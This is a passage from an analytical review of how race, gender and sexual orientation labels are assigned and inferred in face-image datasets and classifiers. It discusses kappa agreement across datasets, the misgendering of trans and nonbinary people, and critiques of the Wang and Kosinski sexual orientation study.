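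Different ideas of race are only one possible reason for that fall. The BFW classifier was trained on 800 people, so its training data covered few kinds of face. Its score on BFW may also be too high, because the dataset has many pictures of each person. If the training and test sets both included pictures of the same person, the classifier could do well by recognising that person. Khan and Fu suggest that having several pictures per person may have made BFW and RFW easier.

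FairFace's Flickr snapshots are also probably harder to classify than RFW's pictures of celebrities, whichever classifier is used. The FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace's own test faces, and the LAOFIW classifier did better on both BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW. If conflicting definitions were the main cause of error, each classifier should have done best on the dataset whose definitions it had learned.

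### The split-dataset control

To test whether the classifiers disagreed because they were trained on too few faces, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For BFW and RFW, they kept all images of a person in the same part. They then used each trio to label the other three datasets and measured agreement within the trio with Fleiss's κ, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. If small samples caused the disagreement, classifiers trained on a third of a dataset should agree with each other less than the four classifiers trained on whole datasets did.

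Classifiers within trios agreed slightly more, on average, than the four full classifiers did. The κ was 0.716 within trios against 0.673 for the full classifiers on BFW's faces, 0.596 against 0.549 on FairFace's, 0.776 against 0.709 on LAOFIW's, and 0.746 against 0.727 on RFW's. Khan and Fu conclude that each dataset follows a fairly consistent set of rules for assigning race, and that these rules conflict between datasets.

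LAOFIW does not fit this conclusion. The three classifiers trained on thirds of LAOFIW agreed with each other less than the four full classifiers did on all three datasets they labelled. On RFW, for example, their κ was 0.636, against 0.727 for the full classifiers. LAOFIW is the smallest of the four datasets, and each third had only about 3,300 faces, so sample size may well matter below a certain point. LAOFIW's labels may also be less consistent, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

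Even for the other three datasets, the control rules out less than Khan and Fu claim. The three parts of FairFace share its annotation rules, but also its source of photographs and choice of countries. If FairFace contains few Ethiopians, so does each third, and all three classifiers will probably make the same mistakes about them. The classifiers in each trio could therefore agree better simply because their training faces came from the same source. A more direct test would be to have one group of annotators relabel a sample from all four datasets and compare their answers with the existing labels.

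The repeated photographs in BFW and RFW give better evidence that the disagreement isn't random. For a person with 25 pictures, the four classifiers produce 100 labels, and Khan and Fu calculated what share of these were the most common one. The classifiers, which were trained on different datasets, agreed on some people in nearly every picture and disagreed on others in picture after picture. If poor lighting or odd angles caused most of the disagreement, it would be spread thinly across many people.

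### Agreement by race and by ethnic group

Khan and Fu next calculated κ among the four full classifiers separately for each racial label.

| Label in the dataset | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| East Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

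The classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black and least, on average, about faces labelled White. The low average for White comes from BFW and FairFace. On the other two datasets, the classifiers agreed less about South Asian faces than about White faces. Among faces labelled White, they were most likely to agree when the person was blond.

The low figure for White is the reverse of what Telles found in Brazil, where people were more consistent about lighter skin. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Brazilian observers use different categories and the classifiers could choose from only four labels. But the kind of human inconsistency Telles described doesn't obviously explain the pattern in the table.

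Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets' Black category covered only a narrow range of people. To check, they collected photographs of eight ethnic groups by hand, two from each region that the four labels are supposed to cover. They took the pictures from lists of politicians, athletes and other public figures, from ethnic festivals, and from travel photographers who had noted the subjects' ethnicity. The four classifiers then assigned a race to each face.

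| Ethnic group | Region | Faces | κ among the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | South East Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

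In three of the four regions, the classifiers agreed almost completely about one group and much less about the other. Khan and Fu read this as evidence that datasets encode racial stereotypes. They argue that the classifiers agree about "Black" faces because the datasets mostly contain one kind of Black face, and that agreement is weaker for Ethiopian faces. They suggest this is because most of the African diaspora in the United States has West or Central African ancestry, so a dataset that relies heavily on American photographs will include few East Africans.

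### Whether the datasets encode stereotypes

By a rough calculation, a κ near 0.5 from only 30 faces and four classifiers has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. The difference between Filipinos and Ethiopians could therefore be chance, but the differences between Koreans and Filipinos, and between Gambians and Ethiopians, are too large for that. Choosing pictures by hand could also skew the comparison. A travel photographer may prefer people who look striking or typical, and agreement could be affected if one group's pictures came mainly from festivals and another's from politicians' official portraits, which are better lit.

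Kappa (κ) can be very low when one label dominates, even if labellers almost always agree. In a set of Korean faces, nearly every prediction should be "Asian". Suppose the four classifiers were unanimous on 32 of the 34 Korean faces and one classifier dissented on each of the other two. Pairs of classifiers would agree 97 percent of the time. If chance agreement were calculated from the predictions for the Korean faces alone, it would also be about 97 percent, and κ would be slightly below zero. If it were calculated as if all four labels were equally likely, κ would be 0.96.

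Khan and Fu report that figure, so they probably did not calculate chance agreement from each group's own faces. The κ of 0.90 for RFW's Black faces also suggests this, because it would be hard to reach if the calculation had used only faces that nearly all received the same label. Label dominance therefore does not seem to explain the ranking. However, Khan and Fu define κ only as agreement beyond chance, so readers have to infer from the results which version they used.

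A more serious difficulty is that a classifier's labels for a group can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, as with the South Asian category. Khan and Fu point out that extending "Indian" to cover all of South Asia also lengthens the category's borders, where people resemble their neighbours on the other side. The Balochi live at the western edge, across parts of Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. The only labels were Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, with none for Middle Eastern people, so the classifiers had to place Balochi faces on one side of a boundary that nobody had defined. Careful human annotators with the same four labels would probably disagree about them as well.

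Other dataset makers group people differently. Khan and Fu mention that DivFace puts people with origins in India and Bangladesh in the same group as people from sub-Saharan Africa. An error rate for that group could not be compared with FairFace's figure for either "Indian" or "Black" faces.

The missing Middle Eastern label might also explain part of the low agreement about white faces. White and South Asian are the closest labels for Middle Eastern people, so classifiers that draw the boundary between the two in different places will disagree about both. No group of comparable size falls between "Black" and its neighbouring labels in these datasets, which would make "Black" easier to agree on whether or not the datasets define it narrowly.

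The comparison between Gambians and Ethiopians is the best support for Khan and Fu's view, since both groups are African, the samples are among the largest, and the gap in κ is 0.31. But this result has two possible explanations. The datasets may contain few East Africans, in which case collecting more faces would help. Or the annotators may have given East Africans a variety of labels. Only then would the annotators' stereotypes be at fault, and better instructions would help.

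### High agreement on generated faces

*SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,710 face images made with a commercial image generator to help develop software that detects pain in older people who cannot report it. The faces represent five racial groups: White, Black, South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern. Two annotators independently judged each person's race, and their answers matched the intended group surprisingly often, for 93.0 and 90.5 percent of the images, with a κ of 0.92. Both annotators' gender judgments matched the intended label every time.

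Taati and colleagues take the high κ values as confirmation that their labels are reliable. But the faces have no race apart from the label, because the people don't exist. The researchers typed a description into the generator, usually with a nationality such as "Nigerian" for Black or "Dutch" for White, and the generator drew a face that fitted it. They told it to leave out hats, scarves and turbans, and afterwards removed the few images that didn't match the description or looked unrealistic. The annotators then had to work out which of five groups the researchers had asked for.

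Ma and colleagues warn about the same problem in studies that use blended faces. Researchers design a face to match their own idea of what biracial people look like, then count it as a success when participants agree. The argument is circular because the blended face has no racial background that participants could identify correctly. SynPAIN's κ does show that the generator's typical "Nigerian" resembles what two annotators expect a Black person to look like.

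With five groups of about equal size, a κ of 0.92 means that the two annotators gave the same answer for about 94 percent of the images. Combined with their individual scores, this implies that they agreed on a group other than the intended one for about 3 to 5 percent of the images, presumably because the generator had drawn a face that looked to both of them like someone from that other group.

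The faces are also less varied than their number suggests. Taati and colleagues used 43 nationalities to generate white people but only nine to generate East Asians. When they compared faces within each group using face recognition software, 5.7 percent of pairs of East Asian women were very similar, compared with 0.3 percent of pairs of white men. Annotators will find it easier to agree about a group if its members look alike, which may partly explain why the κ in this study is so far above the figures for real Filipinos or Balochi.

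*Capturing variability in children's faces* had participants assign each of 500 artificial faces to one or more of 15 racial or ethnic categories, and recorded the share who chose each category. These are explicitly observed labels, and the shares preserve uncertainty that a single label would hide. White was the most common answer for 195 faces, Latino for 79, Black for 77, Chinese for 39 and Filipino for 26.

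Faces made to fit a category can still be useful for testing software. FaceReader, a commercial program that analyses facial expressions, failed to detect a face in 11.4 percent of SynPAIN's images of Black people and 1.0 percent of its images of white people. Since two annotators could usually tell which faces were meant to be Black, the gap is good evidence that FaceReader has trouble with faces that look Black to observers. It does not show how often the program fails on people whose race those observers would disagree about.

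## Labelling gender from appearance

SynPAIN's two annotators sometimes misidentified the intended race of a generated face, but never its intended gender. Strangers usually agree about a person's gender because most people dress and groom themselves in ways that others recognise as a man's or a woman's. They are agreeing about how the person presents, which may not match the person's gender identity.

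### The cues behind the label

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) summarises sociological research in which people judged one another's gender from posture, dress and voice, then justified the judgment by referring to the body. A photograph has no sound, so an annotator relies on hair, clothes, make-up, face shape and setting. Many of these cues depend on choice or circumstance. A trans man who has not come out to his employer may wear a dress to work, and a woman on a building site may wear the same helmet and jacket as the men around her.

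A gender classifier learns whatever cues separate the pictures labelled "male" from those labelled "female", and researchers have to find out afterwards which cues it uses. University of Colorado Boulder (2019) lists hair length and clothing among the likely ones. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on commercial services in which lips, eyes, cheeks and make-up mattered more than hair length. If make-up matters that much, whether someone is labelled "female" depends partly on whether they are wearing it.

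### How research papers defined gender

Keyes read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, the use of software to infer gender from photographs or video. The papers appeared between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Keyes checked each for three assumptions: that there are two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that it shows in the body.

By the percentages Keyes reports, 55 of the 58 papers assumed two genders, 42 assumed that gender cannot change, and 35 tied it to the body. Tying gender to the body was much more common in papers that set out to build gender recognition (82 percent) than in those that used gender only to test a general method (40 percent). In one paper, the researchers wrote of a picture tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", and did not consider that the person might be trans.

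The first count is the most reliable because it can be read directly from each paper's list of labels. The second depends more on interpretation. Keyes counted one paper partly because it called gender, age and race "biological traits", reasoning that nobody can change such traits at will. Many other papers did not discuss whether gender can change.

Keyes also read 12 papers whose researchers used gender recognition as a tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned trans people or any limit in the software's definition of gender. One team compared the software's labels with Twitter users' descriptions of themselves. Of the users who described themselves with words like "wife" or "mom", the software labelled 82 percent as female, and of those who used words like "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86 percent as male. The check covered only people who used such words, so it could not show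 how the software labelled anyone outside the two categories.

### Commercial services and self-described gender

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper on letting users correct a system's guess about their gender, still takes its error figures for transgender people from a test that Morgan Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker published in 2019. They chose seven gender hashtags with the help of queer, trans and nonbinary contacts and collected 350 public Instagram photographs for each, 2,450 in all. Every photograph showed one clear, mostly uncovered face. They used the hashtags as the ground truth, so the labels were self-reported.

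The researchers then ran the photographs through four commercial services, each of which could return only two gender labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| #man | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| #transwoman | 9.4 | 22.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| #transman | 38.3 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
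| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The error rate in the last row follows from the design of the services. A system that can answer only "male" or "female" has no correct answer for a nonbinary person, so better training data cannot lower that rate. The four services were wrong about half the time over all 2,450 photographs, but only about 12 percent of the time without the 1,050 in the last row. A developer who tests only on men and women will report an error rate like the lower one.

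The gap between trans men and other men is far too large to be chance, since a sample of 350 gives a margin of error of about five points either way. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker suspected that the services had learned from a narrow range of male appearance. The choice of photographs may also have affected the results, because some trans men may post pictures from early in their transition, and some people tagged #man or #woman may be trans.

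These error rates combine two kinds of error. Sometimes a service misjudges how a person presents, as when Clarifai classified a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket as male. In other cases, a person's presentation differs from their identity. One trans man in the sample had long wavy hair, winged eyeliner and red lipstick, and Microsoft's image-labelling tool tagged him "woman". Many annotators would probably have called his appearance feminine too. Clarifai described its output as "gender appearance" and used the words "masculine" and "feminine", which more accurately describes what such a system can estimate, although the result is still the wrong gender for the man in the photograph.

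Rondina and colleagues found high error rates for another group, males with Down syndrome. They tested Amazon and Clarifai on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. They could not test Microsoft, which no longer offered gender recognition. Both services identified 85 percent of the males with Down syndrome as male, compared with 94 percent (Amazon) and 97 percent (Clarifai) of the other males. All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or adolescents, and the two sets of pictures came from different sources, so age and image quality may explain part of the gap. About 5 percent of the predictions for males with Down syndrome were wrong despite a reported confidence of at least 99 percent, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have removed those errors.

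### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

Recent accuracy figures for gender classifiers look high. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) quotes 97.4 percent for DeepFace, a widely used free program, on a set of celebrity pictures, and 94 percent for the FairFace classifier on its own benchmark. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025) compared predictions with the self-reported gender of 4,378 fashion models and obtained an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 means no errors. The predictions used the models' names as well as their faces, and the comparison included only men and women.

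An overall figure of this kind can't show how a classifier treats trans people. If one person in a hundred in a test set is a trans man, an error rate of 29.5 percent for trans men adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. None of these three figures replaces the 2019 test. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues surveyed 1,523 people for *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (2025) and found that the social network X misclassified women and LGBTQ+ users more often than other users, but X may infer gender from information other than pictures.

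Many researchers now get gender labels by asking a vision-language model, which answers written prompts about pictures. The wording of the prompt strongly affects the answer when the picture doesn't show the person's gender. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures of faceless or hidden figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models avoided mentioning gender in nearly every answer. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes gendered the figure, usually as male.

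The researchers then told the models to guess "male or female" in one word.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Figures labelled male, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 58–88 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 82–88 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88–97 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40–73 |

The models mostly defaulted to "male" rather than following occupational stereotypes, which would have led them to label nearly all the hairdressers female. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured how closely a model's internal representation of each picture resembled words such as "man" and "woman", and found that changing the clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the association with men. The four models are small and their weights are public, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

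People are often hidden from clear view in real photographs too. *BioPro* (2025) uses a gender-annotated version of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. In this version, 10,780 images have a definite gender label and 3,410 are labelled "unsure gender" because the person is partly covered or facing away. If a developer requires a definite label for the unsure images, nearly a quarter of all the labels will be guesses.

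People also guess gender from appearance. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a human rater and an AI system disagreed about five of 140 generated pictures, typically ones with an obscured face or other ambiguous cues, and the human was more willing to infer a gender. This evidence comes from one rater and very few pictures, but it is a reason not to treat human labels as a neutral standard for ambiguous images.

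A model that can label people "nonbinary" may almost never do so. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a model to label people in generated images as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear/cannot tell". The model labelled 332 of 5,675,715 people "nonbinary", or about six in 100,000. This shows how rarely it connected any appearance with the word, but it isn't an error rate, because generated people have no gender identity. The researchers also looked at a sample of images in which the model had found no recognisable gender, to check whether it was putting androgynous people in that group. They mostly found people who were hidden, blurred or very small.

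Researchers can then exclude such answers when they calculate results. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of how grammatical gender affects generated images, had three models vote "male", "female" or "neither" and recorded three-way disagreements as "neither". It then calculated the male share from the male and female answers alone. If 40 of 100 images were labelled male, 20 female and 40 "neither", that formula would give a male share of 67 percent.

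### Gender in the colour of an image

Some developers want to remove gender from a dataset so that a model trained on it cannot learn stereotypes. Meister, Zhao and colleagues tested whether that is possible in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023). They trained classifiers to predict the labels "male" and "female" from images with more and more information removed. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen picture labelled "female" a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen picture labelled "male". Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent. The results here are for the COCO dataset.

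| What the classifier received | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4 |
| Person only, on a black background | 92.7 |
| Background, with the person's exact outline filled in | 79.6 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4 |
| The person's silhouette only | 74.8 |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| A blank rectangle where the person stood | 58.0 |
| The image's average red, green and blue values | 58.0 |

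The last classifier received only three numbers per picture and no information about shapes. Meister and colleagues attribute its success to the kinds of photograph in the collection. Many pictures labelled "male" show grassy sports fields, while many labelled "female" are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. On average, people labelled female filled 18 percent of the image and people labelled male 13 percent, so a blank rectangle also helped predict the label.

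COCO's gender labels come from captions, whose writers could see the whole scene. They may have written "man" for a snowboarder whose face was covered, and a classifier would learn that guess. But captions can't be the whole explanation, because the average-colour classifier did equally well, at 59.1 percent, on Open Images, where annotators had labelled the people directly.

A classifier can still predict gender from the background of an image when the people in it are covered. Meister and colleagues examined a method that trains one network to erase whatever another could use to predict gender. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8 percent were in the background, and on average it masked about a fifth of each background. This damages the data, because a model trained to recognise skateboards or kitchens needs those pixels. The researchers recommend keeping gender labels and using them to compare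 a model's performance across groups.

They also call what a gender classifier predicts "a nearly incoherent concept", because the classifier could be responding to an umbrella or a running pose. Their results support this only in part. An AUC of 58 percent is far too low to classify anyone reliably, and removing the background from full images lowered the score by less than one point. When a person is clearly visible, a classifier can evidently predict gender from that person's appearance. The objection is stronger for distant or hidden people, because the classifier may have only the setting to use.

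### Alternatives to two labels

IBM's Diversity in Faces, a 2019 collection of annotated face images, gives each face a gender score between 0 and 1. This avoids a sharp boundary but still puts everyone on a single scale, so someone with a full beard and an evening dress could get the same middling score as someone whose appearance suggests neither gender. Users may also mistake such a score for a measure of confidence. In the 2019 tests of commercial services, Clarifai gave a young woman standing next to a statue a score of 0.500002 for female, which reflects the classifier's uncertainty more than her appearance.

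*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites research in which group differences calculated from continuous scores were closer to those from self-reported data than differences calculated after rounding each score to a category. This advantage depends on the scores being calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the people scored 0.7 are in the group.

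The annotators of MIAP, an extra set of labels for people in Open Images, recorded "perceived gender presentation" as feminine, masculine or unknown. The name makes clear that the labels are based on appearance, and annotators can choose "unknown" rather than guess about a figure seen from behind. But the scheme depends on annotators sharing an idea of what looks feminine, and "unknown" can cover both an androgynous person and a blurred one. The careful wording is also easily lost when the labels are reused. Meister and colleagues used them in experiments on Open Images but called the masculine and feminine groups "male" and "female" to match earlier research.

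FACET also labels perceived gender presentation and includes a nonbinary option, which its annotators seldom used. Annotators can apply that label only by assuming that nonbinary people look a certain way. Biometric Update reports that a team built a database of people who identify as nonbinary and claimed 91.97 percent accuracy in classifying them. The classifier may only have learned how those particular people dressed or were photographed, and it would still miss a nonbinary person who looks like most women. Dong and Wang quote Keyes, who objects to labelling gender from appearance at all and calls a trans-inclusive system for "non-consensually defining someone's gender" a contradiction in terms.

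The remaining option is to leave gender out and describe visible features, such as "short hair", but people can still associate these features with a particular gender. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tested 316 such descriptions on 304 people in the United States. Participants rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a nonbinary person had a given feature. No participant rated the same feature for more than one gender. For 53 percent of the descriptions, people associated the feature significantly more with one gender than with the others.

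Participants agreed most about women and least about nonbinary people. They read the phrases without pictures and answered as they thought others would, so the ratings measure shared stereotypes more than private beliefs. Replacing "man" with "chiselled jawline" in a dataset may therefore still lead many readers to assume the person is a man. The change avoids stating a gender that nobody has confirmed, but it leaves auditors without a label for comparing results for men and women.

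### What observed gender labels can measure

The main argument for keeping observed labels is that people who stereotype strangers respond to appearance, much as Airbnb hosts respond to the race they perceive. Dong and Wang give the example of street harassment. A harasser may catcall a nonbinary person he takes for a woman, and a self-reported label would leave that incident out of a count of how men treat people they see as women. Job interviewers likewise act on the gender they perceive. Someone screening written applications, however, infers gender from the name, so a label taken from a photograph would be the wrong one.

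Dong and Wang distinguish whether a gender prediction is legitimate from whether a measurement based on many predictions is valid, two questions that earlier debate had often merged. They argue that no gender prediction is fully legitimate, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They argue that measurements based on many predictions can still be valid for studying what the writer Julia Serano calls traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity. They consider such measurements unsuitable for studying oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including trans and nonbinary people.

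They would permit gender prediction only where it brings a benefit that reasonable alternatives, such as linking records to self-reported data, could not. They would also use it only for results about groups, never for decisions about an individual. Audits of image generators are the easiest case to justify, because they misgender no real person. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses FairFace's two gender labels to measure the share of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces that a prompt produces. Dong and Wang point out that even such an audit reinforces the idea that gender can be read from a face.

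The argument that these labels are valid holds only if they match what the relevant people perceive. A classifier given only a cropped face misses the clothes and hair that an interviewer would notice, and one given the whole picture may be influenced by the background, such as a lawn behind the applicant. Dong and Wang suggest collecting labels from the people whose perceptions matter, such as recruiters for a study of hiring, though this is slower and more expensive than running FairFace.

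Better labels of perceived gender would not help auditors measure how a system treats trans people as a group. An auditor could use MIAP's labels to check whether a captioning system describes feminine-looking people differently from masculine-looking ones, but not whether it describes trans women worse than other women, because both would be labelled "feminine" and nothing else in the data would distinguish them.

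## Labelling and inferring sexual orientation

Sexual orientation is far less visible in a photograph than gender presentation, and few photographic datasets record it. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why datasets of all kinds lack it. Data collectors may not have thought to ask, or asking may have endangered someone or broken privacy law. Orientation can also change over a person's life and mean different things in different societies, in which case no fixed label will stay accurate.

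The danger is greater with photographs, because face recognition can connect a labelled picture to a name. A leaked file of faces labelled "gay" could get people killed. Tomasev and colleagues cite reports of police using dating apps to find and entrap gay people, and of outing campaigns that ended in suicides. Leuner (2019) reports in *A Replication Study* that at least eight countries punished homosexuality or homosexual acts with death.

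Leaving out sexual orientation labels also has a drawback. Most people are heterosexual, so readers tend to assume that anyone without a label is too, and they overlook the gay and bisexual people in the data.

### Wang and Kosinski's experiment

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tried to infer sexual orientation from faces. Their 2018 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on a US dating website. Everyone in the sample was white. About half were looking for a partner of their own sex, and Wang and Kosinski labelled them gay. They labelled people looking for the other sex heterosexual and left bisexual people out. The labels were therefore based on whom people said they were seeking on one website, which may not match how they identify.

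Wang and Kosinski used VGGFace, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, to turn each cropped face into about 4,000 numbers. They condensed these numbers and fitted a simple statistical model, separately for men and women, to convert them into a probability of being gay. They scored the model by AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a gay person above a heterosexual person of the same sex.

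| AUC (%) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one photograph per person | 81 | 71 |
| Model, five photographs per person | 91 | 83 |
| Human judges | 61 | 54 |
| Second model, positions of facial features only, five photographs | 85 | 70 |

In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang describe the study as a warning. They argue that companies and governments already held billions of facial images and ran similar software on them, so gay people needed to know what it could reveal. They say the results disturbed them and they thought hard about whether to publish. They used only standard tools and public data so that the paper would give no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy.

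Wang and Kosinski also offered an explanation for why the model worked, though that warning doesn't depend on it. They reported that, on average, gay men's faces were slightly more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine than straight women's. They linked this to prenatal hormone theory, according to which hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

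### Grooming, glasses and camera angle

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, of Google, and Todorov, a Princeton psychologist, proposed a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They looked at the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had published and noticed eyeshadow on the average straight woman's face and glasses on the average gay man's. They then asked 8,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk 77 yes/no questions about appearance and habits, along with questions about gender and orientation.

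The survey answers matched the pictures. Lesbians wore much less eyeshadow than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 percent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Among men in their forties, those attracted to men had just as much facial hair as the others, which suggests that the difference among younger men has more to do with fashion than hormones. Wang and Kosinski had suggested testosterone as a reason for straight men's darker faces, but straight men in the survey were also more likely to work outdoors.

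Agüera y Arcas and colleagues next tried to guess orientation from the survey answers alone. For each pair of one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the woman who didn't wear eyeshadow was the lesbian, choosing at random if both or neither wore it. This rule was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six more questions, about things such as hair length and lipstick, raised accuracy to 70 percent, close to the face model's 71 percent for women when it used one photograph per person. The essay gives no such figure for men, on whom the model did better. The survey shows that ordinary choices about appearance carry enough information to explain the model's score for women, but it can't show which cues the model used.

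Grooming does not change the position of someone's jaw, yet the model based on facial features still worked. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest camera angle as an explanation. A selfie taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and one taken from above does roughly the reverse. They suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, which would make the men look more "masculine" and the women more "feminine" without any difference in bone structure.

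Kosinski and Wang reply that VGGFace had learned to recognise the same person across different photographs, which should make it ignore anything a person can easily change. The outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70 percent for men and over 60 percent for women, and the model also worked on Facebook pictures. But the camera angle changes the outline too, and people choose their Facebook pictures as carefully as their dating pictures. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, add that the Facebook test identified gay men partly by their "likes" for pages such as "Gay and fabulous", so these men wanted others to know. Kosinski and Wang also report that the faces their model ranked as most likely to be straight men or lesbians often had the shadow of a baseball cap on the forehead, so the model evidently used some features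 that people can change.

Research on human judges has not settled whether sexual orientation can be inferred from faces. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance once photographs had the same lighting, pose and grooming. In another study, participants identified gay men with 58 percent accuracy from pictures the men had posted of themselves, and 52 percent from pictures posted by friends. *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences* disputes that photo quality explains such results, and counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people guessed orientation from faces better than chance.

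### Leuner's replication and later tests

John Leuner repeated the experiment for a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 photographs from dating sites and no restriction on race or country. He again took orientation from the gender each user was seeking and excluded anyone interested in more than one. He added a test in which he shrank each face to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. The table gives his results for one photograph per person.

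| What the classifier received | AUC, men (%) | AUC, women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped face | 68 | 77 |
| Positions of facial features | 62 | 72 |
| Twenty-five coloured squares | 63 | 72 |

The squares predicted orientation as well as the positions of facial features did, although they contain no usable information about the shape of a nose or jaw. Brightness and colour evidently differed between the groups, perhaps because of make-up, lighting or editing.

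Leuner's results also differ from the original study's in ways that count against a single biological cause. His models did better on women, while Wang and Kosinski's did better on men. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the first study and among the worst in his. Leuner suggests that some straight transgender women in his sample may have made the women easier to classify by orientation.

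He also tested some of the proposed explanations. His main model lost almost no accuracy on men when he balanced the groups for facial hair or for glasses, so neither accounts for the result alone. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation, though he had already discarded pictures taken from steep angles. He also ran his models on portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves in more and less stereotypical styles. The predictions did not change with the style, but that test had only six pictures of three people.

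The choice of websites is a more serious problem. All the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site. Before filtering, about 90 percent of the gay men's and 93 percent of the gay women's photographs came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising which website a photograph came from. Leuner acknowledges that sites may compress images differently, and their users may also come from different countries. He describes splitting the data between training and testing by photograph rather than by person, so the models may have been trained on other photographs of some test subjects.

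In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang, a different researcher from Yilun Wang, tested the role of presentation more directly by covering more and more of each dating photograph until only a thin border of background was left. The border still predicted orientation significantly better than chance, and so did three numbers giving the average brightness of red, green and blue. Theories about faces cannot explain a prediction from the background, though the result leaves open how much the face adds. It also shows that blurring or masking a picture may not hide the pictured person's orientation.

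Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. That is fair for their privacy warning, since people who post pictures of themselves reveal something whether the cue is the shape of their jaw or the lighting. But both studies weaken the case for a biological explanation of the result.

In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman later published a reanalysis of Wang and Kosinski's data by researchers who wished to remain anonymous. They shuffled the order of the shared records, reapplied the published selection procedure, and got AUCs below 57 percent instead of 81 and 71. Gelman had not run the code himself. The shared files also contain noise added to protect people's identities. If the shuffling separated faces from their labels, that could have caused the near-chance scores. Until someone openly checks the reanalysis, it is a reason to distrust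 the exact figures in the 2018 paper.

### What a flag means in a whole population

In all these experiments about half the people were gay. A classifier that does well on such a sample can still be wrong about most of the people it flags elsewhere. Suppose that 5 percent of a population is gay, and that a classifier flags 70 percent of gay people (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 80 percent of everyone else (its specificity). For 1,000 people, the results would be:

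| | Gay | Not gay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

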